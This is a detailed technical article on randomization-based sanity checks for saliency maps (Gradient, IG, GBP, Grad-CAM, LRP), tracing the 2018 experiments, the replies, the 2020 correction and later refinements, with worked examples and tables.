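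The GBP and Guided Grad-CAM maps did not change at any step. For Gradient and IG, the correlation dropped at first, then fell remarkably little as randomization moved through the middle layers. The researchers concluded, for all the methods together, that networks with random weights produce maps that resemble those of trained networks, both visually and quantitatively.

They suspected that if a network computes $f(g(x))$, with $g$ for the lower layers and $f$ for the upper ones, a map depends mostly on $g$ and hardly on $f$. LRP's inventors later used the same decomposition to defend maps that change little when the upper layers are altered. The Google Brain group added that a convolutional network handles images sensibly even before training, citing an experiment in which a classifier built on an untrained network's features reached a test error of 2% on MNIST. A map drawn from an untrained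 network can therefore show the outline of an object.

### The reply by two inventors of Integrated Gradients

In June 2018 Sundararajan and Taly replied that the finding came from two choices in the analysis. The workshop paper had dropped the signs of the attributions and included pixels that IG must score as zero in any network. They confined their reply to IG and MNIST, though they thought the same choices probably mattered elsewhere. They said they were not vouching for any saliency method, only arguing that the experiment had not shown the methods to be untrustworthy.

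The first issue was the black pixels. The workshop paper had used a black reference input, as IG's inventors recommended, and IG then gives zero to the nearly 80% of MNIST pixels that are black. Two IG maps of the same digit therefore share hundreds of zeros, whatever the two networks compute. When absolute values are taken, these pixels tie for the lowest rank in both maps, which raises the Spearman correlation between them.

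A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Let $p$ be the share of pixels that are zero in both maps, and suppose that the two maps rank the remaining pixels in unrelated orders. Scale the ranks to run from 0 to 1. The split into low pixels and high pixels is the same in both maps and contributes $p(1-p)/4$ to the covariance of the ranks. The variance of the ranks has the same term plus $(1-p)^3/12$ from the ordering among the non-zero pixels. Dividing one by the other gives

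$$\rho = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

| Share of pixels that are zero in both maps | Correlation between otherwise unrelated maps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 20% | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.98 |

The last row is the MNIST case, and it explains why the workshop paper found correlations near 1 for IG. The same would happen with any two networks. Sundararajan and Taly simulated this effect with vectors of 784 numbers, the size of an MNIST image, and found a correlation above 0.8 even with only half the entries zero.

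They therefore repeated the comparison on only the non-black pixels of 50 random digits, and randomized a small convolutional network from the top, as in the workshop paper. The correlation now fell sharply as soon as the output layer was randomized, but it settled at about 0.4 rather than 0.

They traced this remainder to IG's formula, which with a black reference input multiplies the averaged gradient by the image itself. When the weights are random, IG is in effect the image times a vector of random numbers. Two such products correlate somewhat because they share the image. A pixel of brightness 1 will outrank a pixel of brightness 0.1 unless its random factor is less than a tenth of the other's. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied digits by pairs of random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437. The IG maps of the trained and randomized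 networks had about the same correlation, which means they had nothing in common beyond the digit.

Sundararajan and Taly also objected to taking absolute values, which hides whether a pixel raised the class score (a positive attribution) or lowered it (a negative one). When they kept the signs, the correlation over all pixels fell to 0 as they randomized the network. The black pixels do not distort the correlation here, because their zero attributions now rank between the negative and positive values.

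A ten-pixel image with six black pixels shows all of this at once. The numbers are invented:

| | Six black pixels | Pixel 7 | Pixel 8 | Pixel 9 | Pixel 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG map, trained network | 0 each | 4 | 3 | −2 | −1 |
| IG map, random network | 0 each | 2 | −4 | −1 | 3 |

The Spearman correlation between the two rows is 0.92 for absolute values over all ten pixels. It is exactly 0 for absolute values over only the four bright pixels, and for signed values over all ten. The workshop paper used the first calculation, the only one of the three that makes the maps look alike.

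Sundararajan and Taly found the same problem in the pictures when they redrew the MNIST maps with positive and negative attributions in separate colour channels. Parts of a figure 8 flipped from positive to negative as the network's weights were randomized. The trained network's maps appeared to highlight whole strokes, while those of the randomized networks looked disjointed.

They also pointed out that the sum of IG's values, which completeness ties to the class scores, shrank towards zero as they randomized the network. A viewer cannot see this, because software stretches every map to the same brightness range before display. The shrinking total is weak evidence for IG's sensitivity, because the random weights had a standard deviation of only 0.01, and weights that small push every score towards zero.

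They conceded that a careless picture can lose information that the attributions contain, because people look at the pictures and do not read the numbers. They agreed that the field needed further work on how to draw the maps and on how viewers interpret the difference between a random map and a real one. This is a large concession, because an ordinary IG heatmap in 2018 usually showed rescaled absolute values on a single colour scale, and the differences between random and real maps disappear in that form.

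### The two tests in the conference paper

The Google Brain group expanded the work into *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in December 2018. The group also added a note to the workshop paper that the new paper addressed Sundararajan and Taly's concerns. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* has two forms of its model randomization test.

Cascading randomization is the procedure from the workshop paper. On Inception v3 it took 17 steps, each randomizing the filter weights, biases and normalization variables of one more block. After the first step, only the layer that computes the class scores is random. After the last, no learned values remain. The sequence shows how far into the network the randomization must go before a map changes.

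In single-layer randomization, which the paper calls independent randomization, one layer gets random weights while all the others keep their trained ones. This separates the effect of a middle layer from the effect of the layers above it, which cascading randomization cannot do.

The researchers kept Inception v3, and their copy put the right class among its top five guesses for 93.9% of the ImageNet test images. Their small convolutional network, with two convolutional layers and a dense layer of 1,024 units, reached 99.2% on MNIST. The fully connected network, with layers of 2,500 and 1,500 units, reached 98.7%. They also trained these last two kinds of network on Fashion MNIST, which has small pictures of clothes in the same format as MNIST's digits. A conference reviewer had asked how far the result depended on the choice of random values. The paper's appendix reports the same findings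 with new weights drawn from a bell-shaped distribution and from a uniform one.

Adebayo and colleagues took up the reply mainly in how they compared the maps. They reported Spearman correlation both with and without the signs, and drew the maps both in absolute values and with different colours for positive and negative. For the ImageNet photographs they added SSIM and HOG similarity. HOG similarity divides each picture into cells, records the directions in which brightness changes within each cell, and correlates the records for the two pictures. They did not adopt the reply's correlation over non-black pixels, so their absolute-value curves for the digits and the clothes still include the shared zeros, and the ImageNet results are the better guide.

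They disagreed about the vanishing totals. In a footnote, they acknowledged that rescaling hides the sum of IG's values, but argued that this does not change how people perceive the pictures.

### Results by method

The workshop paper had put all the methods in one basket. The conference paper separated them:

| Method | The map as the network becomes random | Numerical comparison on Inception v3 | Verdict in 2018 |
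|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes | Signed rank correlation falls to about 0 | Pass |
| Grad-CAM | Changes | SSIM stays high | Pass |
| Gradient x Input | Still shows the object after several steps | Signed rank correlation falls to about 0; absolute rank correlation, SSIM and HOG stay high | Split |
| IG | Still shows the object after several steps | Same as Gradient x Input | Split |
| GBP | No change | SSIM stays high | Fail |
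| Guided Grad-CAM | No change | SSIM stays high | Fail |

The gradient method was classed as insensitive in the spring, but by December it was one of the two methods that passed the randomization tests. The theory of Nie and colleagues had already given reason to expect guided backpropagation (GBP) to fail, and the new experiment showed this failure on standard networks without any assumptions about the weights.

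In the paper's main example, a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, a viewer could still make out the bird in the Gradient x Input and IG maps after several blocks had been randomized. Yet the signed rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. On Inception v3, the signed curves for Gradient, Gradient x Input and IG overlapped. By that measure, IG is as sensitive to the weights as Gradient, which passed the test.

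So the reply's claim about the numbers and the workshop paper's claim about the pictures were both right. Adebayo and colleagues showed why the pictures mislead in their discussion section, where they multiplied a fixed image by two unrelated random vectors in place of two gradients. Sundararajan and Taly had gotten their 0.424 from the same experiment. Both products look like the image with grain on top. Viewers recognize the bird because it is in the photograph, and they can't see that the signs have been randomly reshuffled.

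Two readers traced the effect to the role that black plays in these methods. One of the reviewers of Adebayo and colleagues' submission called that role the main reason to avoid Gradient x Input and its relatives. A pixel value of zero can mean "no ink" in a picture of a digit, but in a photograph black is a colour like any other. According to a milder summary on ShortScience (2019), a site where readers review papers, the tests count strongly against IG's all-black reference input but not against the method, and a better estimate of "nothing there" would make the test fairer.

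A different reference input would help less than this suggests. IG multiplies by $x - x'$, and if $x'$ is a uniform grey, then $x - x'$ is the same photograph with its brightness shifted. For two neighbouring pixels of brightness 0.9 and 0.5, the factors are 0.9 and 0.5 with a black reference input, and 0.4 and 0 with a grey one at 0.5. The grey reference blanks out grey parts of the picture and the black one blanks out black parts, but the edge between the two pixels remains in both cases. A reference input that varies with the image, such as a blurred copy, removes more of the scene but leaves the edges, which the eye relies on.

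Grad-CAM's pass is also questionable. In the SSIM comparison on Inception v3, it scored in the top cluster with GBP and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. A likely reason is that Grad-CAM starts from a coarse grid, sets its negative values to zero and enlarges the result, so two maps can share large flat areas, which SSIM treats as nearly identical. The researchers saw clear changes in the pictures and called the method sensitive. That may well be correct, but by SSIM alone they would have had to fail it.

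The appendix extended the cascade to DeepLIFT, LRP's ε-rule and a method that perturbs the image instead of using gradients. It also included a run in the opposite direction, from the first layer up. These additions followed requests from the reviewers. One wanted more methods that were not variants of the gradient, and another asked whether the classifier layer would still matter most if the randomization began at the input.

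### Shuffled labels

A network with random weights differs crudely from a trained one because it cannot classify anything. The label randomization test instead compares two trained networks with the same architecture. The researchers trained one on the true labels and the other on a copy of the training set with randomly shuffled labels, so that one picture of a seven might be labeled "two" and the next "nine". They trained the second network until it matched the shuffled labels on more than 95% of the training images, then drew maps from both networks for the same test images.

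A large network can fit shuffled labels because it can memorize them. An influential experiment by Zhang and others had already shown that standard image classifiers easily fit random labels, and Adebayo and colleagues borrowed the idea. The shuffled labels have no connection to the pictures, so memorizing them doesn't help with new images, and test accuracy was no better than guessing. Training still produced the weights, but they contain no information about what distinguishes a seven from other digits.

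The paper explains the purpose of randomizing labels with a medical example. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produces the same saliency maps as one trained on the correct diagnoses, the maps don't explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis. The example was plausible, since other researchers had used GBP in a pipeline that detects shadows in ultrasound images.

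The researchers ran the test on MNIST and Fashion MNIST with the small networks. Across both tests, they judged that Gradient and Grad-CAM pass and that GBP and Guided Grad-CAM fail. For the other methods, visual inspection and rank correlation give different results.

One reviewer was not convinced that an unchanged map is a fault here. To memorize that a particular seven is labelled "two", a network has to recognise that seven, which it can only do by its strokes. A network that classifies sevens properly also uses the strokes, so a perfectly faithful method might highlight much the same pixels for both. The objection is strongest for MNIST, where the strokes are the only thing in the picture. It is weaker for signed maps, because a stroke that counts for "seven" in one network need not count for it in the other. After the researchers replied and added experiments, the reviewer raised the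 paper's score but still thought it lacked a thorough discussion of this point.

Two networks can also share features without sharing any training, so the same difficulty affects the model randomization test, though less obviously. Researchers began to examine it systematically in 2021.

### Edge detectors and a one-layer network

An edge detector marks places in an image where brightness changes abruptly. It uses no network and no training data, so its output cannot explain a prediction. Adebayo and colleagues put edge-detector pictures of a junco, an ear of corn and a wheaten terrier next to the saliency maps for the same photographs. Several maps looked strikingly similar to the edges. GBP and its variants, which had barely responded to randomization, were the closest by SSIM.

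The comparison with an edge detector serves as a control for the viewer's interpretation. An edge detector run on a photograph of a terrier will outline the terrier, and someone who has just read the prediction "terrier" will be tempted to mistake the outline for the reason for the prediction. Adebayo and colleagues called this a risk of confirmation bias. The comparison is weaker as evidence against a particular saliency method. Two of the reviewers noted that some resemblance is expected because neural networks process edges, and that the differences between a saliency map and an edge image might reflect the model. The submission compared the images only by eye, and the final version added the SSIM and HOG scores after the reviewers asked for numbers.

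To find out where the edges come from, the researchers worked through two models simple enough to solve by hand. For a linear model with random weights, Gradient and SmoothGrad return the weights themselves, which look like white noise, and IG with a black reference input returns a noisy version of the image. (The paper's derivation has a stray factor of one half, which makes no difference to the picture.)

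The other model slides a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$S(x) = \sum_{i,j} \max\big((w * x)_{ij},\, 0\big)$$

Here $(w*x)_{ij}$ is the filter's response at position $(i,j)$. Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the response is at least zero and 0 elsewhere. Away from the border, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\; w_{kl}$$

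The image enters this formula only through the switches $a$. In a smooth region the nine neighbouring switches are all on or all off, and the gradient is the same from pixel to pixel, either zero or the sum of the filter's weights. At an edge some switches are on and others off, so the gradient takes a different value and the edge shows up in the map, although nobody trained the filter to find it.

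The arithmetic fits in a small table for a one-dimensional image and a filter that covers two neighbouring pixels. The image is a row of six pixels with one edge in the middle, between brightness 1 and 5.

| | Filter (−2, 1) | Filter (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Image | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 |
| Filter responses | −1, −1, 3, −5, −5 | 2, 2, 6, 10, 10 |
| Switches | off, off, on, off, off | on, on, on, on, on |
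| Gradient at each pixel | 0, 0, −2, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1 |

With the filter (−2, 1), the gradient is zero everywhere except at the edge. With the filter (1, 1), every switch is on and the edge does not appear in the gradient, since the lower values at the two ends come from the border of the image. Whether edges appear therefore depends on the filter and cannot be determined from the formula alone. One reviewer called the analysis "rather hand wavy" for this reason. Another raised the more basic objection that a one-layer convolutional network with pooling is a kind of edge detector, so a map that shows edges may explain it correctly. Both comments seem fair. In this model, the architecture alone can put edges into a map, and Adebayo and colleagues only suggested that something similar might happen in deep networks.

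They concluded that a method whose output does not depend on the weights may still convey something about the architecture, but that people should use it only for questions the architecture alone can answer. They hoped the paper would lead to stricter evaluation of new methods and did not intend it as a final verdict on existing ones.

### The correction of November 2020

The paper's harshest result concerned GBP and Guided Grad-CAM. Adebayo and colleagues wrote in the 2018 text that, across all architectures and datasets, the two methods "show no change regardless of model degradation". An appendix figure gave an example from a network that estimates a patient's age from bone images. The GBP map for a radiograph of a child's hand looked virtually the same after every weight in the network had been randomized.

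In November 2020 the researchers posted a third version of the preprint. In the accompanying note, they wrote that they had updated the GBP experiments because of a bug, and that the results and conclusions remained the same. But the erratum in *sanity checks saliency*, the repository with the paper's code, states that an earlier version of the paper had called GBP completely invariant to the randomization of weights, and that "this is not the case". GBP still ignores the weights of the higher layers, but randomizing the lower layers distorts its maps.

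The paper's wording changed accordingly. The second version, like the conference paper, reported that GBP showed no change no matter how much of the network was randomized. The third version limits the invariance to the higher layers and counts the two methods as failures for that reason.

The note reaches the right conclusion but describes the results too generously. GBP still fails because the network weighs one class against another in its upper layers, and a map that ignores those layers cannot explain the choice. Working independently with a different software package, Sixt and colleagues had found before the correction that GBP maps stay the same when the last layer of VGG-16 is randomized. The claim that GBP ignores the network altogether no longer holds. The hand radiograph illustrated that claim, since every layer in its comparison network was random, including the lower ones, so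 it is safer not to rely on the image.

There were reasons for suspicion in 2018. According to Nie and colleagues, guided backpropagation recovers the whole image from a random convolutional network but only part of it from a trained one, so the two maps can look similar but should not be identical.

Guided Grad-CAM should have raised questions as well, because it is the product of the Grad-CAM map and the GBP map. If Grad-CAM changes when the top layers become random, as the paper reported, then the product must change too, even if GBP does not, and it must be zero wherever Grad-CAM is zero. A reviewer of Adebayo and colleagues' submission noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM pictures looked pixel for pixel like the GBP pictures beside them, and that one was lit in the top left corner although Grad-CAM was zero there. The same reviewer asked, "Was the implementation correct?" about a sentence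 that described GBP as setting activations, rather than gradients, to zero. It is unclear whether any of this had to do with the later bug.

Outsiders could not easily check the result. The conference paper gave a web address where the code would be available, but the reader on ShortScience noted that it was still not there on 17 July 2019, seven months after the conference. The correction came 16 months after that note. The conference proceedings still contain the original sentence, so anyone who cites that version for the claim that GBP does not depend on the model at all is citing a result the researchers have withdrawn.

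## Later tests of the randomization test itself

A saliency method fails the model randomization test if its maps for a trained network and a randomized one look alike. This verdict is sound only if a correct map would differ between the two networks and the similarity measure would detect the difference. From 2021 on, several research groups tested these assumptions and found that neither always holds.

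### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, questioned whether a correct map would differ between a trained and an untrained network. An MNIST image contains only a digit. An untrained convolutional network can already represent the digit well, and a network trained to read digits also has to use its strokes. A perfect saliency method might therefore highlight the digit for both networks and so fail the test. ImageNet has a milder form of the problem, because most of its photographs show one centred object that matches the label.

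They described the problem in the language of causal inference. The test asks whether the choice of network, trained or random, affects the map. The task, meaning the combination of images and labels, influences the trained network, which learns from it, and also the images for which researchers draw maps. It is therefore a confounder, a common cause that can distort the comparison. The usual remedy is to compare the networks within each task and average over the tasks:

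$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

Here $S(x; M_t)$ is the saliency map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, $M'$ is the random network, and the last factor is the probability that an image like $x$ comes from task $t$. The 2018 test is the special case where the sum contains only the natural task, such as reading digits.

Yona and Greenfeld added artificial tasks that require a trained network to use parts of the image that an untrained one would not. In the simplest, they deleted the bottom half of about half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell the damaged images from the intact ones. An intact seven could come from this task or from ordinary digit reading. If the two tasks are equally likely to begin with, the artificial task gets a weight of 1/3 in the sum and digit reading gets 2/3, because only half the images in the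 artificial task are intact. The GBP map for the network trained on the artificial task clearly differed from the one for the random network.

Two other experiments used images with more than one object. One added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, each with 99% accuracy. The first network's maps highlighted the added shape, and the second's highlighted the digit. The other experiment combined two small ImageNet photographs in each image, one from a group of five classes that included espresso and one from a group that included baboon. The correct label was always the class of the photograph from the espresso group. After fine-tuning, an 18-layer ResNet reached about 77% accuracy. Its maps for an espresso next to a baboon highlighted only the espresso, while the maps for an untrained ResNet and for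 one without the fine-tuning highlighted both.

Gradient and GBP both passed these modified tests, so Yona and Greenfeld saw no reason to prefer one over the other based on the sanity checks. They suspected that the checks, done carefully, are too weak to distinguish between the many existing methods. They did not dispute that a method whose maps are independent of the network is useless for debugging it.

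Their evidence is pictures they compared by eye. They also repeated the 2018 paper's claim that GBP gives nearly the same MNIST map for a trained and a random network, although the November 2020 correction had already limited that claim to the upper layers. Still, the espresso result is what one would expect from a method that shows which parts of an image get through the filters, because fine-tuning can change the filters so that baboons no longer get through. The espresso result compares different networks, whereas Nie and colleagues compared the maps for different classes in one network and found that GBP's hardly changed. GBP can therefore locate the espresso without showing why the network chose "espresso" over "banana".

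### Images, text and multiplication by the input

A method's result also depends on the kind of data. In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) compared the full IG formula with the averaged gradient alone, which omits the factor $x - x'$. They randomized an Inception network from the top. From the third step on, the maps without the factor looked random, while the full maps still showed the object. The SSIM between original and randomized maps was almost half as high without the factor. The Spearman correlation fell to about zero at the first step for both versions, so the factor explains why SSIM and rank correlation had disagreed about IG in 2018.

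They then fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers. IG scores every number, and the researchers added up the scores for each token. Here both versions changed as soon as the randomization began, and the median cosine similarity to the original explanation was close to zero.

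They attributed the difference to the summation, in which positive and negative scores cancel. A short calculation makes this more precise. Suppose the random network's gradients are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A pixel with the factor $d$ gets a score with standard deviation $|d|$, so bright pixels stay prominent even with random gradients. A token with the factors $d_1, \dots, d_n$ gets the score $\sum_i d_i g_i$, whose standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sum_i d_i^2}$, the Euclidean norm of the factors. The factors (0.6, −0.8) and (1, 0) differ but have the same norm. If the norm is about the same for all the tokens in a sentence, their scores have about the same typical size, and the map shows no pattern from the sentence.

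The experiments were small, with ten random trials per layer and ten examples to check that the first was typical. The recommended comparison of explanations with and without the multiplier takes little work and separates the image's contribution from the network's.

### Why noise scores well

Binder and colleagues examined the similarity measure. For one small window of two maps $A$ and $B$, SSIM is

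$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\mu_A\mu_B}{C_1 + \mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2}\times\frac{C_2 + 2\sigma_{AB}}{C_2 + \sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean in the window, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{AB}$ the covariance, which is positive when the two maps tend to be bright in the same places. $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small positive constants. The first fraction compares average brightness. It cannot exceed 1, because $2\mu_A\mu_B$ is never larger than $\mu_A^2 + \mu_B^2$. The second fraction compares the patterns.

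In the randomization test a low SSIM counts as a success. If the means and variances are fixed and the covariance is not negative, the second fraction is smallest when the covariance is zero. The whole expression is then at most

$$\frac{C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

If two maps have equal means, variances of 1 and a covariance of 0.6, their SSIM with $C_2 = 0.01$ is 1.21/2.01 = 0.60. Two maps of pure noise with the same variances and no covariance score at most 0.01/2.01 = 0.005. These calculations use expected values. In a real window, the covariance of two noise patches fluctuates around zero, but the scores stay small. Binder and colleagues also proved similar results for Spearman correlation and the mean squared difference.

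The proof is short, and it is unsurprising that unrelated maps have low SSIM. The result matters more for methods that are only partly noisy. Suppose a method's maps for the trained and the randomized network have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.6. Adding independent noise of variance $n$ to each map reduces the correlation to $0.6/(1+n)$, which is 0.3 for $n = 1$ and 0.15 for $n = 3$. The method now looks more sensitive to the weights, although its maps contain less information about the network.

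Earlier research had found that the gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, and Binder and colleagues think this is why some gradient-based methods do so well on the test. As suggestive evidence, they point to the mean squared difference between the maps for the original and randomized networks, after rescaling each map so that its average squared value is 1. Two unrelated maps with a mean of zero would differ by 1 + 1 = 2, and Gradient and IG came close to 2. But a faithful method would also reach 2 if the two networks relied on unrelated sets of pixels. A score near 2 therefore does not distinguish a noisy method from a faithful one, so it is not evidence for or against Gradient.

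### What randomizing from the top leaves in place

During most steps of cascading randomization, the lower layers keep their trained weights. Binder and colleagues argued that pixels these layers ignore must stay blank in any faithful map, and they gave two other reasons why such a map should change only in part.

One concerns the shortcuts in a ResNet, also called skip connections. If researchers randomize a single layer inside a block, the shortcut still delivers the old signal. In a 34-layer ResNet, the scores of the 1,000 classes before and after such a randomization were clearly correlated for the three photographs they tried. Near a given image, the network is roughly a sum

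$$\hat f(x; \theta_R) = A(x; \theta_R) + B(x)$$

in which only $A$ depends on the randomized weights $\theta_R$. A faithful map should keep the part that explains $B$. LRP maps behaved this way: the part that came through the shortcut stayed the same, and the weaker part that came through the randomized layer changed. The argument is convincing because the class scores themselves moved so little, which one can measure without any saliency method. It applies mainly to single-layer randomization, however, and only to networks with shortcuts. Inception v3, the large network of the 2018 experiments, has none.

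The other reason applies to any ReLU network. A randomized layer multiplies the activations below it by random weights, and an activation that was large before usually still contributes more than a small one. Take a set $X_L$ of large activations and a set $X_S$ of small ones, with every member of $X_L$ at least $K$ times as large as any member of $X_S$. The weights are normally distributed with mean zero. If the large set's total contribution to a unit is positive, the probability that the small set's total matches or exceeds it is at most

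$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\sqrt{|X_S|/|X_L|}}\right)$$

| Ratio $K$ | Small activations per large one | Probability at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.09 |

Binder and colleagues applied the formula to activations from three trained networks and also found low probabilities. The regions that activate the lower layers most are therefore likely to dominate the map after randomization.

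The theorem covers a single unit, and it concerns the size of a contribution, not its sign. Suppose two activations are 10 and 1, and the trained weights are 0.5 and 0.8, so that the contributions are 5 and 0.8. Random weights of −0.7 and 0.9 give −7 and 0.9. The first contribution is the larger in size both times, but with the random weights it counts against the class. A signed map would show this reversal, while a map of absolute values would look much the same. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the problem is particularly strong for absolute values and refer to the 2018 reply by Sundararajan and Taly, who had asked for signed values. Trained upper layers may also have learned to give a small activation a large weight, in which case randomizing them should change a faithful map more than the theorem suggests.

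High similarity after randomizing the top layers is therefore weak evidence against a method if its maps contain only absolute values, and stronger evidence if the maps have signs and the class scores have changed.

### Occlusion tests give the opposite ranking

The critique began with two kinds of test that gave contradictory results. Binder and colleagues ran both on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0. In the occlusion test, they took the first 1,000 images of ImageNet's validation set and blurred the 30 highest-ranked patches of each image one after another. GBP and several LRP variants did better than Gradient, Gradient x Input and IG. In the randomization test, GBP did worse than those three methods.

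The paper concluded that the similarity score "should only be used as a binary test", which can show whether randomization affects the maps but cannot rank methods. The 2022 preprint had rejected only comparisons between methods that both pass, but the 2023 CVPR conference version dropped this qualification. Neither version disputes Adebayo and colleagues' premise that changing the weights should change the network's behaviour and therefore the map.

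Binder and colleagues admit that occlusion is an imperfect standard, because a partly blurred photograph is not a natural image and the result depends on what replaces the hidden patches. In its defence, they add that occlusion concerns the trained network, whereas nobody will ever deploy a network with random upper layers.

Occlusion results can depend heavily on what replaces the removed pixels. Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ranked IG, LRP and a gradient map in four versions of an occlusion test. The versions removed either the most or the least influential pixels first, and filled the gaps either from the training set or with an image-generating diffusion model. IG came first in two versions and last in the other two. So the disagreement between occlusion and randomization does not by itself show which is wrong.

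Binder, Montavon, Müller and Samek were among the inventors of LRP, and the randomization test had served as a reason to discard many LRP rules, so they had an interest in finding fault with the test. That interest matters little for the SSIM theorem, which does not mention LRP and which anyone can check in a few minutes, or for the class scores in the skip-connection experiment. It matters more for the choice of occlusion as the standard, since LRP does well on it, and for the examples of how much a faithful map should change. These examples are LRP maps, so they assume the faithfulness that is in dispute. The proofs also do not affect the rank-one result of Sixt and colleagues, because the near-identical maps for two classes come from one trained network, without any randomization.

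### Repaired versions of the test

One response to the sanity checks was to change the saliency methods so that they would pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified Gradient x Input and LRP by adding competition among labels. The modified versions, which both passed, use the gradients of all the class scores instead of only the chosen one and set irrelevant pixels to zero. The paper also called for subtler checks, since randomizing a layer or corrupting the labels disrupts a network drastically.

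Hedström, Weber and colleagues proposed two new versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), having first presented them at a workshop as *Sanity Checks Revisited* (2023). Weber and Lapuschkin, two of the four researchers, had also worked on the 2022 critique.

Smooth MPRT (Model Parameter Randomisation Test) is meant to remove the advantage of noisy methods. It averages each network's saliency maps over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, then compares the averages. The SSIM scores of gradient-based methods rose, meaning that they looked less sensitive to the weights, while those of GBP and the $z^+$-rule barely moved. The largest gap between any two methods shrank by roughly a tenth, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removes most of the noise, then noise explains only a small part of the differences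 between methods.

Efficient MPRT drops the comparison of two maps altogether. It sorts the values of a map into 100 bins and computes the entropy of the resulting histogram, where $p_i$ is the share of pixels in bin $i$:

$$\xi(e) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \hat q = \frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained network and $\hat e$ the map for a fully randomized one. Entropy is low if most pixels have similar values and high if the values are spread evenly over the bins. A random network has nothing definite to explain, so a faithful method's map should become more complex after randomization, and the score $\hat q$ should be positive. Suppose 100 pixels fall into four bins as 90, 5, 3 and 2 for the trained network and as 40, 30, 20 and 10 for the random one. The entropies are 0.43 and 1.28, and the score is about 2.

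This avoids the SSIM problem and requires only two maps per image. But a histogram doesn't record where pixels are. If randomization moved every bright pixel from the bird to the sky without changing the histogram, the score would still be zero. Maps that are already noisy for the trained network also have less room to become more complex. This may be one reason GBP ranked above Gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the 2018 result.

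The results give little support for any ranking of the methods. Hedström and colleagues tested ten on ImageNet, MNIST and Fashion MNIST, and none was consistently the best. As a control, they added a method that returns random numbers. It usually ranked low under Efficient MPRT, but in some settings LRP's ε-rule, Grad-CAM or SmoothGrad ranked lower by small margins.

They also evaluated the original test and the new versions. A good test should give stable results when the image or the weights change slightly, and different results when they change severely. A reliability score between 0 and 1 combines these requirements. In all 16 combinations of network, dataset and group of methods, one of the new versions scored highest. But most margins were small. The original's scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.69 and Efficient MPRT's from 0.55 to 0.74. Each new version also scored below the original in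 four of the 16 combinations.

The order of randomization made a larger difference. When Hedström and colleagues randomized VGG-16 and ResNet-18 from the first layer up, as Binder and colleagues had suggested, every method's maps changed more than in the usual order. GBP and the $z^+$-rule had looked almost insensitive to the weights but now seemed to depend on them. The networks' accuracy fell to chance after the first randomized layer in both orders, so the extra change in the maps did not come from greater damage to the predictions. Randomizing the first layer scrambles the input to all later layers, but the usual order starts with the last layer and leaves those below it intact at that step.

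All ten methods changed to some degree, and Hedström and colleagues concluded that they all pass the yes-or-no test. This weakens the compromise Binder and colleagues offered. If a method passes whenever its maps respond to any of the weights, then GBP and the $z^+$-rule pass, even though each produces nearly the same map for different classes. Randomizing only the top layers still exposes this fault, as does directly comparing the maps for two classes, which needs no random network.

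### Recent uses and refinements

Researchers were still refining the test in 2026, and their results confirm that the choice of similarity measure can determine whether a method passes. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) introduces an image classifier with built-in explanations and compares maps before and after full randomization. It uses several measures, including cosine similarity, rank correlation and the overlap between the top 10% of positions in each map, which would be about 0.10 for unrelated rankings.

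| Method | Cosine | Rank correlation | Top-10% overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| qZACH's own explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| IG | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |
| Grad-CAM on image patches | 0.919 | 0.028 | 0.189 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 1.000 | −0.130 | 0.141 |
| RISE (random masks) | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |

RISE fails by cosine similarity but does best of these five by overlap, while IG does best by cosine and worst by overlap. Cosine similarity is misleading for nearly flat maps. The maps (1.00, 1.01, 1.02) and (1.02, 1.01, 1.00) rank their three pixels in opposite orders, but their cosine is 0.9999 because all the values are close to 1. For this reason, *qZACH-ViT* warns against reading the cosine in isolation. It calls IG the most clearly sensitive method under all its measures, but the overlap column contradicts this.

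A number such as 0.225 also needs a baseline. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which presents a tool for explaining weather models, adds controls that provide one. It randomizes a model with five different seeds, then correlates the maps from the trained and random models with one another and with the input. If the trained model's map is no closer to a random model's map than two random models' maps are to each other, the remaining similarity comes from the input or the architecture. Sundararajan and Taly used the same logic in 2018, when they compared IG's remaining correlation with the correlation between two random vectors multiplied by the same digit. In a case study of Hurricane Laura, the figures show the random seed whose map is most similar to the trained model's, which is the choice least favorable to the methods. IG and Gradient x Input both did well in this case and on 100 other predictions.

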